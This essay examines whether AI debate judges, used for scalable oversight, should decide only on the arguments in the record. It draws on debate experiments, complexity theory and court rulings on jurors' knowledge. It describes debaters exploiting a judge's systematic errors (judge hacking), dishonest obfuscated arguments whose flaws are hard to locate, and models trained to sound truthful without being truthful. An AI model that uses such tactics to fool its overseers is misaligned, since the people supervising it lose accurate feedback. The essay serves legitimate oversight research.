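# Should AI debate judges decide only on the arguments presented?

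## How AI debate works and what its judge decides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a method for supervising AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge can be a human or a machine, and is usually less capable than either debater. Developers can use the verdict to answer the question. They can also use it as a reward in training, so that over many debates the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins.

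An AI judge is normally a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. In training, it has picked up both facts and mistakes about almost any subject debaters might argue about. Whoever designs the debate has to decide whether the judge may use what it learned.

### Answers the supervisor cannot check

Companies that build language models steer them largely with human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely looks true, training will produce models that sound truthful but may not be.

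*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, so rating a single draft costs too much. A second AI system trained to find flaws can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly see whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. But the criticism may itself be wrong or misleading, so the rater then needs a criticism of the criticism, and repeating this step enough times turns the process into a debate.

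Debate is one approach to the general problem of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. The approach depends on one claim, which Irving and colleagues word as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater that lies should expect its opponent to expose the lie, so telling the truth becomes the best way to win. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting, but they also support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve and to check.

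### One debate, from question to reward

In the 2018 protocol, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with someone who asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would at first side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening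 answers, having forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, not knowing about the expedited service.

In the vacation debate, each debater gives its strongest reply to the last statement instead of listing everything relevant to the trip. The argument therefore follows a single line and stays short enough for a person to read. A debater that switches to a new answer halfway through ("Wait, no, Hawaii!") loses, because it has abandoned the answer it was defending.

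The record is everything put before the judge in a debate (the question, the answers, the arguments and any verified evidence). The judge's background knowledge is what it believes before the debate begins. In the vacation example, the passport problem is in the record, while the impression that Bali is warmer than Alaska comes from the judge's background knowledge.

Experiments with language models have used more orderly formats. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used three rounds: an opening statement, a critique of the opponent's argument, and a rebuttal. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither could see the other's current argument, and each had at most 150 words per round. Each could also write out reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton,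 Siegel et al., 2024) kept much of this format and also tested a version in which the debaters take turns. Experimenters usually assign the sides, but in what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given on its own, and the other has to oppose it.

A mathematics problem suits a less symmetrical format. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, criticises it within a word limit. In a longer version, Alice then responds. The judge decides only whether Alice's original final answer is correct.

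To train on a verdict, developers have to turn it into a number. Kenton and colleagues (2026) ask their judge eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters and judges were people competing on leaderboards, had the judge state probabilities instead. A debater's score is log₂ *p*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The judge's score is log₂ *p*\* − 0.05*t*, where *p*\* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Suppose the judge extends the debate twice and finishes 80 percent confident in the correct answer. The debater defending that answer scores about −0.32, its opponent −2.32 and the judge −0.42. The logarithmic score rewards the judge for reporting its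 beliefs honestly. The debaters' scores depend only on what the judge ends up believing, whether or not it is true.

### Two uses of a verdict

Someone who needs an answer to one question can run a debate and act on the verdict, as a hospital might with a difficult diagnosis. The debate has no further use after that, so all that matters about the verdict is whether it is right.

The 2018 proposal was mainly for training, where the verdict is a reward meant to change how the debaters behave later. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can answer a question directly, without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, studying debate as a source of reward labels for a stronger model's answers rather than as an aid to a human or a way to recover the right answer. Many judges are machines because training requires far more verdicts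 than people have time to give. Irving and colleagues already suggested training a model to predict the human judge's decisions and having it judge most debates.

The case for restricting the judge can differ between the two uses. A judge with a false belief about a drug may give one wrong verdict in a single debate about it. In training, a judge that never changes brings that belief to every debate on the subject and rewards the debaters each time they argue in line with it. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, list prior beliefs among the weaknesses that advanced systems may learn to exploit.

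A judge's true beliefs can also cause a problem. A judge that recognises the right answer can reward the debater defending it even if that debater argued badly. This is harmless, and probably welcome, for a single question. It is more doubtful as a training signal, because the debater is rewarded without learning to make the case, which it will need to do on questions where the judge knows nothing. This does not show that training should restrict the judge to the arguments presented. A judge that ignores what it knows will also reward every falsehood the opponent fails to catch, and debaters can learn to produce such falsehoods.

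### Baselines, and judges that know less

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues designed the set-up as a worst case of training on human ratings, so the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and it tries just as hard when it does. They also doubled the consultant's length limit so that a round of consultancy holds as much argument as a round of debate, and the remaining difference is the presence of an opponent.

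In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and decides without hearing any arguments. This baseline helps account for the judge's background knowledge, since a judge that decides correctly after a debate may have already known the answer. Carro and colleagues account for it differently, by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence level before the debate and again afterwards.

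Experiments also need a judge at a disadvantage to the debaters, to stand in for a person overseeing a system more capable than any human. One way is information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories. The debaters quote from the story, and the judge can see which quotations match the text word for word. The other way is to use a weak judge, a model less capable than the debaters, which may see the same material they do. Shah and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Hiding a text gives the debaters an advantage only in knowledge, whereas future systems will probably also reason and persuade better than their supervisors. A weak model may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts become a very noisy training signal.

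The choice also determines how much a ban on background knowledge can matter. A judge who has never read the story has almost nothing to set aside, so the ban makes little difference and an experiment provides little evidence about its effects. An AI judge may still know the stories, because they are in the public domain and may have been in its training text. But a weak judge hearing a debate about chemistry or history may well know something decisive, or wrongly believe that it does.

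### Two traditions in court

Courts have dealt with a similar choice for centuries. In adversarial systems, the tradition in England and the United States, the opposing sides choose the issues and supply the evidence, and the court decides on what they present. Lawyers call this principle party presentation. In inquisitorial systems, which developed in continental Europe, the judge leads much of the inquiry and may call for evidence or question witnesses unprompted. In practice, legal systems mix the two. Under the rule of judicial notice, for example, even an adversarial court can accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it, such as the day of the week on which a certain date fell. AI debate borrows the adversarial contest, but its designers can combine it with a more active judge.

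### Four kinds of judge

Should an AI judge, then, have to keep its background knowledge out of the verdict? Four designs give different answers:

- A record-only judge rests its verdict on the record and adds no facts of its own.
- A free-use judge may use its background knowledge without telling the debaters.
- A notice-and-reply judge may use a fact from outside the record only after announcing it and hearing both debaters on it.
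- An inquiring judge may ask questions, run checks, search for evidence or raise issues itself.

The four kinds of judge would handle the vacation debate differently. Suppose Bob says that expedited service takes two weeks, and the judge remembers reading that the passport office has suspended the service. Alice doesn't mention it. A record-only judge has to accept Bob's claim and choose Bali. A free-use judge gives Alice the win without telling the debaters why. A notice-and-reply judge tells both debaters about the suspension, and Bob may answer that it ended last month. An inquiring judge could look up the passport office's current processing times.

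The strongest short argument for confining the judge to the arguments presented is that debaters can't answer a belief the judge never voices. Debate is supposed to work because each side can attack whatever might decide the question against it. If the suspension did end last month, the free-use judge has made a mistake that Bob could have corrected in one sentence if he had known what the judge believed.

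The strongest short argument against confining the judge to the record is that the judge will sometimes have to reward a claim it knows to be false, because the record contains a refutation only if the opponent thought of one. If the suspension is still in force, a judge confined to the record sends the traveller to Bali without a passport, even though the one fact needed to prevent this was available.

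Published experiments lean towards one design or another, often through a line or two in the judge's instructions. Carro and colleagues come close to a record-only judge. They tell AI judges not to rely on general knowledge, but also to take into account a belief they held before the debate, which in many runs the experimenters had assigned. For questions with no hidden source, Kenton and colleagues (2024) ask the judge to choose the correct answer based on the evidence presented and do not mention its prior knowledge, which in practice leaves room for free use. Michael and colleagues had judges write down their thoughts and current probabilities between rounds, where the debaters could read and answer them. This resembles notice-and-reply, but judges did not have to disclose every fact they relied on. Khan and colleagues included an interactive debate in which the judge could question either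 side, a modest form of inquiry.

The mathematics judge of Kenton and colleagues (2026) doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. Under its instructions, a solution may use standard definitions and well-known undergraduate-level facts without proof, but it counts as incorrect if it cites an advanced result without a complete proof. The prompt also includes a warning that Alice may cite results that do not exist. The judge has only its own knowledge of mathematics to decide which results are standard and which are advanced.

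## What counts as the judge's background knowledge

Anyone who bars an AI judge from using its background knowledge has to decide what the ban covers. One option is the mathematics judge's rule, which lets it assume undergraduate facts but not advanced results. A short debate about a piece of software illustrates some other options.

Suppose a programmer has written a function that returns the number of days in any month, and two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether it works for every year from 2000 to 2200. Alice defends the function and says it correctly gives February 2100 twenty-nine days because 2100 is a leap year. In fact 2100 is not a leap year, because a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400 and not just by 4. Bob misses the error and objects instead that the function fails for month 13. Alice replies that the specification only allows months 1 to 12. The judge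 knows the rule about century years, so the question is whether it may use that knowledge to decide the debate.

### Six kinds of knowledge

A judge could bring any of the following to this debate:

- Language and logic: it understands Alice's sentences, and sees that one wrong output is enough to make the function incorrect.
- Common sense: it takes for granted that a date function should match the calendar people actually use.
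- General facts: it knows the rule about century years.
- Specialist knowledge: it knows that some programming languages number the months from zero, so that month 1 is February.
- Facts about this very case: it saw this function during training, together with a bug report about February 2100.
- Conclusions it reaches by working the problem itself: it traces the code for the year 2100 and sees what comes out.

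A judge needs language and logic to read the record, so no ban can cover them. Common sense is just as indispensable, though easier to overlook. Alice never says that February comes once a year, or that the person who ordered the function wants real dates. If debaters had to state every such premise, they would run out of words before reaching the point in dispute, and the judge would need still more common sense to understand those premises. New Mexico's highest court has accepted the same point about jurors. In *State v. Mann*, Serna (2002) quotes a 1924 decision, according to which jurors without everyday knowledge and impressions "could not be had".

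The boundary between common sense and general facts is hard to draw. Cox (2026), in *Judging What Jurors Know*, cites the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which a lawyer discredits a witness because everyone on an Alabama jury knows that grits take twenty minutes to cook. A Brooklyn jury would probably have needed an expert to tell them. The boundary also changes over time. In 1633 the Earth's movement around the Sun was a specialist's claim that most people thought was false, and now schoolchildren learn it.

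The leap-year rule is close to this boundary. Programmers tend to know the rule for century years, while many other people know only that leap years come every four years. One proposed test, which Fraher attributes to a Professor Mansfield, would let jurors use a belief as background if a substantial number of people in the community hold it. The test depends on how common a belief is, so it could admit the simplified rule as easily as the correct one. It is also unclear how to apply the test to a language model, which has learned from the writing of people in both Alabama and Brooklyn but belongs to neither community, so a designer would have to choose one.

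Cox wants courts to find out what the jurors in a particular trial actually know before admitting expert testimony. The designer of an AI judge could similarly ask it a few questions before the debate. The answers would show whether the judge knows about century years, but not whether it should be allowed to use that knowledge.

A judge can also work out conclusions for itself without using any outside facts. Suppose the record includes the specification, which states the leap-year rule in full. The judge can then divide 2100 by 400, get 5.25, and see that Alice is wrong. A record-only judge may not add facts, but this one has added only arithmetic, so a designer who wants to prevent this needs another kind of rule.

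### What the judge may see, rely on and raise

An instruction to stick to the debate can combine three restrictions. One limits what the judge can see, like the information asymmetry Kenton and colleagues (2024) used in their reading tasks. This restriction needs no enforcement, because a judge cannot use an article it never received, but it doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training.

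A second restriction limits the grounds on which the judge may decide. A judge under this restriction can know that 2100 is not a leap year, but it may not give Bob the win for that reason. The designer can't enforce this by withholding material, and instead has to instruct the judge and then either hope it complies or check its stated reasons, which may differ from its actual ones.

The remaining restriction limits which issues the judge may raise. A judge might trace the code and find that it gives April 31 days, although the specification in the record says 30. The judge can see this mistake from the record alone, so a limit on grounds would let it decide against Alice, but a limit on issues would not, because neither debater has mentioned April.

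The leap-year error is the reverse case. Alice brought up February 2100, so the issue is already in the debate, and the judge only needs permission to rely on the calendar rule. A designer has reason to restrict grounds if they worry that the judge's facts may be false, and should restrict issues if they worry that the judge will make the debaters' arguments for them. The phrase "decide only on the arguments presented" could mean restricting grounds, issues, or both.

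### Where courts draw the line for jurors

Courts face the same difficulty with jurors, who must decide on the evidence but bring other knowledge with them. Courts haven't always wanted jurors with no prior knowledge of a case. In medieval England, according to Cox, jurors had personal knowledge of the cases they decided and acted more like informed witnesses. In fourteenth-century London, members of the relevant guild regularly decided trade disputes. American courts now mostly rely on ordinary jurors and have expert witnesses supply specialist knowledge.

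The clearest modern distinction is between general life experience and facts about the case. *Warger v. Shauers* (2014) arose from a road accident. During deliberations, one juror told the others that her daughter had once caused a crash, and that being sued would have ruined her daughter's life. Warger asked for a new trial, arguing that the juror had concealed her bias during pretrial questioning. His evidence was another juror's statement about what she had said. A federal rule excludes such evidence, with a few exceptions, including one for improper outside information that reached the jury. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this exception did not apply. *SCOTUS* (2014), the Wisconsin State Public Defender's summary of the decision, describes the Court's distinction between "external" matters, such as publicity and information about the particular case, and "internal" ones, which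 include jurors' general experiences. The daughter's accident was internal because it gave the jurors no specific knowledge of the crash they were judging.

The Court set the boundary in *Warger*, but it was not recommending that jurors reason from their relatives' accidents. The rule prohibits almost all testimony about what jurors say to each other while deciding a case (Park, 2014, *Testimony about juror statements during deliberations not admissible to show dishonesty*). American law protects the privacy of the jury room even when this leaves a doubtful verdict standing. The designers of an AI judge can read whatever reasoning it writes down and run it again with different instructions, so they have less reason than a court to let a doubtful verdict stand.

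Sometimes a single detail determines whether knowledge counts as background knowledge or as knowledge of the case. Serna discusses a Nevada trial over the theft of two calves, in which a juror who was a ranch foreman estimated the cattle's weight and contradicted the defence. The calves turned out to be at his ranch, and Serna treats this as knowledge of facts directly related to the case. By the same reasoning, a foreman from another ranch would only have been drawing on his experience. An AI judge that remembers a bug report on Alice's function is like the juror in the trial, because it knows something about the specific thing in dispute.

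Courts have disagreed about jurors' specialist knowledge. In *People v. Maragh* (New York Court of Appeals, 2000), the prosecution said that a man had punched his girlfriend in the abdomen and that she had died of internal bleeding. The defence said she had died of an air bubble in a vein, and one of its experts testified that she had not lost enough blood to die from it. Two jurors were nurses. One told the others that, in her medical experience, losing that much blood could have caused the kind of fatal heart failure at issue. The other estimated the volume of blood loss herself and shared her estimates. The jury acquitted the man of manslaughter but convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and the Court of Appeals ordered a new trial.

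*People v Jerge* (Himelein, 2011) sets out the test from *Maragh*. A juror goes too far by making a specialist assessment of a material issue, beyond ordinary jurors' knowledge, and passing it on to the others "with the force of private, untested truth". The court feared that the other jurors would defer to a professional among them over the evidence and their own judgement. Similarly, the trial court in a 2011 malpractice case published by New York State Courts told jurors not to share any professional expertise with one another. In *People v. Camacho*, by contrast, a juror relied on his training as a nurse without telling the others, and the court found no violation. It noted that his training had merely confirmed the medical evidence.

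New York's rule is therefore strictest about knowledge that a juror shares with the others. That makes sense if the danger is one juror swaying the other eleven, but a single AI judge has nobody to sway. For the debaters, a nurse who stays silent is worse than one who shares, because they cannot answer a belief that the judge doesn't disclose. The phrase "private, untested truth" applies to AI debate much better than the concern about sharing does.

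*Jerge* also shows that the result of the test depends heavily on what the person applying it thinks everyone knows. Some jurors in a child sexual abuse trial had told the others that the victim's behaviour, including her trouble recalling dates, was typical. Two of them had mentioned having backgrounds in the field. Himelein found no misconduct, partly because the evidence about who had said what was weak and partly because he thought any casual newspaper reader would know that victims often report late and cannot give exact dates.

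New Mexico gives jurors more room. In *State v. Mann*, a six-year-old boy had died with a screwdriver in his chest, and his father said the boy had fallen on it. A physicist testifying for the defence called this possible but a "freakish accident", and had not calculated how probable it was. A juror who was an engineer did the calculation in the jury room. He broke the father's account into five events, such as the screwdriver landing with its blade upwards, and put a number on each:

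1/10 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/20,000,000

The defence, echoing a dissenting judge in the court below, complained that the juror had "added his own testimony of probability and physics". The state supreme court disagreed because, in its view, he had been working on evidence the defence itself had introduced, and jurors may rely on their professional and educational background when they deliberate. Serna cites similar rulings from other states, including one about a pharmacist who doubted a witness's account of the drugs she had taken and one about a mechanic who didn't believe a truck had overheated.

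The engineer's sum shows what can go wrong when judges work the problem themselves. Multiplying the five figures gives the right answer only if each one already accounts for the events before it, and the engineer supplied the figures himself. Even a correct result would have measured only how rare such an accident is. To judge the father's guilt, the jury would also have had to consider how rare the alternative was. The physicist might have pointed this out, but he never heard the calculation. Serna is right that a conclusion drawn from the evidence differs from new evidence, and it would be odd to punish the one juror who could explain his reasoning. But the calculation relied on assumptions that nobody had put to the defence, and a language model can produce a page of such assumptions in seconds.

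### Three instructions to AI judges

Prasad and Nguyen (2025) give the strictest of the published prompts in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a study of how confident language models are of winning. They had a panel of six AI judges assess 60 debates on policy questions. They told each judge to decide solely on the arguments made in the debate and added: "Do not introduce outside knowledge or opinions." Their list of errors to avoid includes "intervention", meaning that a judge brings in its own arguments or evidence. Together, these instructions restrict both grounds and issues.

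Other parts of the same prompt require the judge to go beyond the debaters' arguments. When a debater cites a source, the judge has to ask whether it is "generally considered reliable and unbiased", which a transcript will rarely show. The judge also has to look for contradictions within each side's case and be highly sceptical of anyone who infers a cause from a correlation, so it may raise objections that the opponent never made. Prasad and Nguyen warn the debaters that unanswered arguments count as conceded, but they tell the judge to assess how strong such an argument was to begin with, based on its logic and supporting evidence. Alice offered no evidence for her claim about 2100, so a judge could reasonably treat it as either conceded or unproved.

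The panel was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7 percent of the time. Prasad and Nguyen do not rely on the panel's verdicts. They tested only one version of the prompt, so nobody can tell how much the conflicting instructions contributed to the disagreement.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) give a much looser instruction, asking for a choice based on the evidence presented. "Based on" need not mean "based only on", so a judge could use its own knowledge to weigh the evidence. The instruction also covers very different tasks. Some of the questions are artificial logic puzzles, where outside facts are of little use. Others are mathematics problems that the judge could try to solve itself, or college-level questions on a wide range of subjects, where it may simply remember the answer. In these tasks the debaters have no hidden article to quote from,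 so the evidence consists mostly of their own assertions. A judge could follow the instruction faithfully whether it checked all of those assertions against memory or none of them.

Carro and colleagues restrict the judge for an unusual reason. They want to see whether debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs, so they assign the judge a belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The judge must decide using only that belief and the arguments, without general knowledge, but may revise the belief if the debate provides "sufficiently strong reasons". This makes the judge's starting point explicit, which neither of the other prompts does, but it leaves the judge with little to measure those reasons against. Suppose one debater describes an airline flying supersonic passengers across the Atlantic, and the other calls this a misreading of test flights. A person would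 use everything else they knew about aviation to decide which was more plausible, but the judge isn't allowed to do that.

The prompt for a single judge also repeats the answer the judge gave before the debate. If that answer came from general knowledge, the judge has to take the conclusion into account while disregarding the facts behind it. Carro and colleagues wanted to imitate people who start out right or wrong, so none of this matters much for their purpose, but it would matter to someone who copied the wording for a judge that has to get answers right.

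### The leap year and the missing library function

The definition of a record-only judge, which adds no facts of its own, settles some of these questions. The judge may use language, logic and common sense to draw conclusions from the record, but not general facts, specialist knowledge or anything it remembers about the case. In the debate about the date function, it finds that Bob's objection about month 13 has failed and that nobody has disputed Alice's claim about 2100. It therefore declares the function correct, even though the program will eventually print a date that does not exist. If Alice had added that 2100 is divisible by 4, the judge could have checked the division and become more confident in the wrong answer.

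A free-use judge remembers the rule about century years and decides for Bob. The verdict is right, but Bob's only argument was bad, and neither debater learns why he won.

In another version of the debate, the judge is the one in error. The function handles leap years correctly, but it calls a second function from a library, which is a collection of shared code. The library's maintainers have removed that second function from the current version, so Alice's program crashes. Bob says that the library has no such function. Alice ignores him and talks about leap years. The record-only judge accepts Bob's unanswered objection and correctly decides for him. The free-use judge learned about the library from documentation written before the removal. It clearly remembers the function, so it concludes that Bob is mistaken and gives Alice the win. Bob could have quoted the maintainers' announcement,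 but he didn't know that the judge needed to see it.

In both debates, an unanswered claim conflicts with the judge's memory, and the correct verdict depends on which is true. If the judge's memory is right in a fraction *p* of such conflicts, a free-use judge decides correctly with probability *p* and a record-only judge with probability 1 − *p*. For a single verdict, free use is better when *p* is above one half. But *p* may be well below the judge's accuracy on ordinary questions, because in these conflicts one capable debater has contradicted the judge's belief and the other has not objected. Sometimes this will happen because both debaters know something the judge does not.

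## What debate theory requires the judge to know

Whether a judge's memory is right more than half the time depends on the judge. Debate theorists have studied the more general question of how little a judge needs to be able to do for the right side to win. In their results, the judge's own knowledge plays a small role, but it is hard to remove.

### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for a practical amount of work. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

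Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system can give it a proposed solution to check, it can also answer those in NP. Letting an opponent reply adds another level, because the judge can then find out whether Alice has an opening statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further exchange adds one more level. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide anything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains P and NP and, as far as anyone knows, much else.

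The proof starts by rewriting any question in PSPACE as a statement of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that...", ending in a condition that a polynomial-time program can check. Alice picks the moves and Bob picks the replies. Alice can always win if the statement is true, and Bob can always win if it is false. The judge checks only the condition at the end.

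Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only two, so he challenges the three. Alice splits the three into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two. She now claims one prime among 8 and 9 and another among 10 and 11. Bob challenges her on 8 and 9, and Alice has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3 and declares Bob the winner.

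The judge also checks at each step that Alice's two figures add up to the total she is defending, but never counts the primes. The debate took four halvings for 16 numbers, and would take 100 for a range of 2^100. All the claims Alice might have to make form a tree, with the full range at the top and single numbers at the bottom, and the debate follows one path down it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree because Bob chose it, and he would have chosen a path to any error he could find.

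The judge here uses its own ability to add and to test whether a number is prime. A record-only judge may use these skills too, since they are logic and arithmetic. The theorem therefore gives no reason to let a judge rely on remembered facts, but it does require the judge to be right about the last step.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Most questions people care about can't be settled by a calculation. Whether a study has a serious flaw, for example, is a matter of judgement that nobody can write out as a program. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) model this judgement as an oracle, complexity theory's term for a black box that answers a question in one step without revealing how. Human time is scarce, so they look for debates in which the judge consults the oracle as rarely as possible.

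*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, describes the basic protocol in three steps. Alice writes out all her reasoning, including a prediction of what a human would say wherever the reasoning calls for human judgement. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and consults the oracle at most once, however long Alice's reasoning is.

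People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also has a version with probabilities. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts a three-quarters chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

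In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), an oracle can include search results, camera or sensor readings, and the outputs of other software, as well as a person's answers from memory. The model therefore covers a judge who draws on background knowledge, reads verified evidence or looks things up, but not one whose only source of answers is the debaters.

The basic model also takes the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so the protocol would not correct a false belief that all the human judges share. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes noise, which a designer can reduce by sampling more answers, from systematic error. Asking the same language model eight times would repeat a systematic error. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid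 Debate*, consider computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. For these computations, the judge can question a single AI system without a second debater. They argue that a result that depends on every human answer would not be very meaningful.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, counted across the question and the debate, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. It proves that the problems a judge can decide by inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a fixed advice string of modest size for each question length.

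Suppose the judge's checking procedure consists of a million elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every one, and Bob points to an operation she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means, because 2^20 is about a million. It then reads three more bits, for that operation's two inputs and its output, to check whether Alice made a mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) give a figure of around 20 queries for a question of a million bits. This is close to the minimum for any question in which every bit matters, but the theorem allows a multiple of it. By the same method, a checking procedure with a trillion operations would take 43 queries. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and each query covers a single bit, far less than a person would recognise as a question. It remains open whether so few queries are enough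 when the judge is a language model, whose workings the debaters cannot exploit in this way.

### What the debaters' words cannot settle

These models suggest an argument against banning the judge's knowledge altogether:

1. A debate ends in a disputed claim.
2. The judge has to settle that claim.
3. The debaters' words alone cannot settle it.

If all three premises are true, the judge needs something that the debaters did not write. Debates can also end when a debater gives up, but this is compatible with the first premise. A debater in the 2018 protocol resigns because it expects nothing more to change the judge's mind, so it is still acting on a prediction of how the judge would settle the claim.

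The third premise is the one to test. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a general form of this idea in one of their proofs. If Alice always argues for heads and Bob for tails, whichever of them is lying can say exactly what they would say if they were telling the truth. The transcript is then the same however the coin landed, so a judge who reads nothing else must give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

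A debate record can contain more than the debaters' words. In the reading experiments, a verified quotation proves that the quoted sentence is in the story, whichever debater quoted it. For mathematics, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) suggests that debaters might have to supply proofs that the program Lean can check mechanically. Both devices shift the judge's trust to outside sources, either whoever loaded the correct story into the quotation checker, or Lean and whoever translated the question into its formal language.

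So the third premise holds for bare assertions but fails when the record contains the right verified evidence. The argument rules out a judge who receives nothing trustworthy from outside the debaters, but a record-only judge can avoid the problem if the record includes a suitable source. The leap-year debate's record didn't include one, so only the judge's memory could have settled the matter.

Even verified evidence usually takes some background knowledge to interpret. In an experiment in the 2018 paper, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing six pixels in total, which they could choose but not fake. The judge was a small neural network that saw only those pixels. It recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The judge could interpret so few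 pixels only because the researchers had already trained it to do so. The successful lies were mostly about the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only the pixels that made up the digit, so the honest one could not show an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. If so, these mistakes came from a limit on the evidence, and more background knowledge might not have prevented them.

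### The judge only needs the last step

The judge still should not vote on its own opinion of the whole question, because it would then be answering alone and would lose the extra power that the debate was meant to provide. If the judge in the prime-counting debate had voted on a hunch that seven was about right, Bob's challenges would have made no difference.

A debate may leave the judge very little to decide, as in a software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025). An AI has written a large change to a program, and a critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The AI traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a library function, the AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to find out which version is running, and can ignore the rest of the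 program.

The judge may sometimes not need to know what the words in an argument mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". If both sides accept the premises, a judge who has never heard of either term may still be able to see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and say that only experiments can show whether people judge such inferences reliably.

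A judge's background knowledge can also interfere with judging. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge believes is false, neither may ever defend it, because a debate follows only one path. Irving and colleagues connect this with belief bias, people's tendency to evaluate an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. Their remedies include choosing better judges and taking a majority vote. Telling the debaters about the belief, as a notice-and-reply judge does, would also help.

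The theory therefore favours a judge who uses its own knowledge only to decide the last disputed claim. Letting the judge use its knowledge freely does not impose that limit, and forbidding it to add any facts is too strict whenever the last claim depends on something missing from the record.

### Errors that neither debater can find

So far, Bob has always been able to find the mistake in Alice's argument, but Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that in practice debaters in his position often can't. In debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

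A simple example uses RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Quick tests prove that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none, arguing that there are no factors below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that she must be wrong somewhere, but he can't reliably say which range to challenge. If he could, he could use the same ability to find the factors, which is far too hard. Alice can keep splitting the ranges, and whichever small range the judge finally checks will almost certainly contain no factor.

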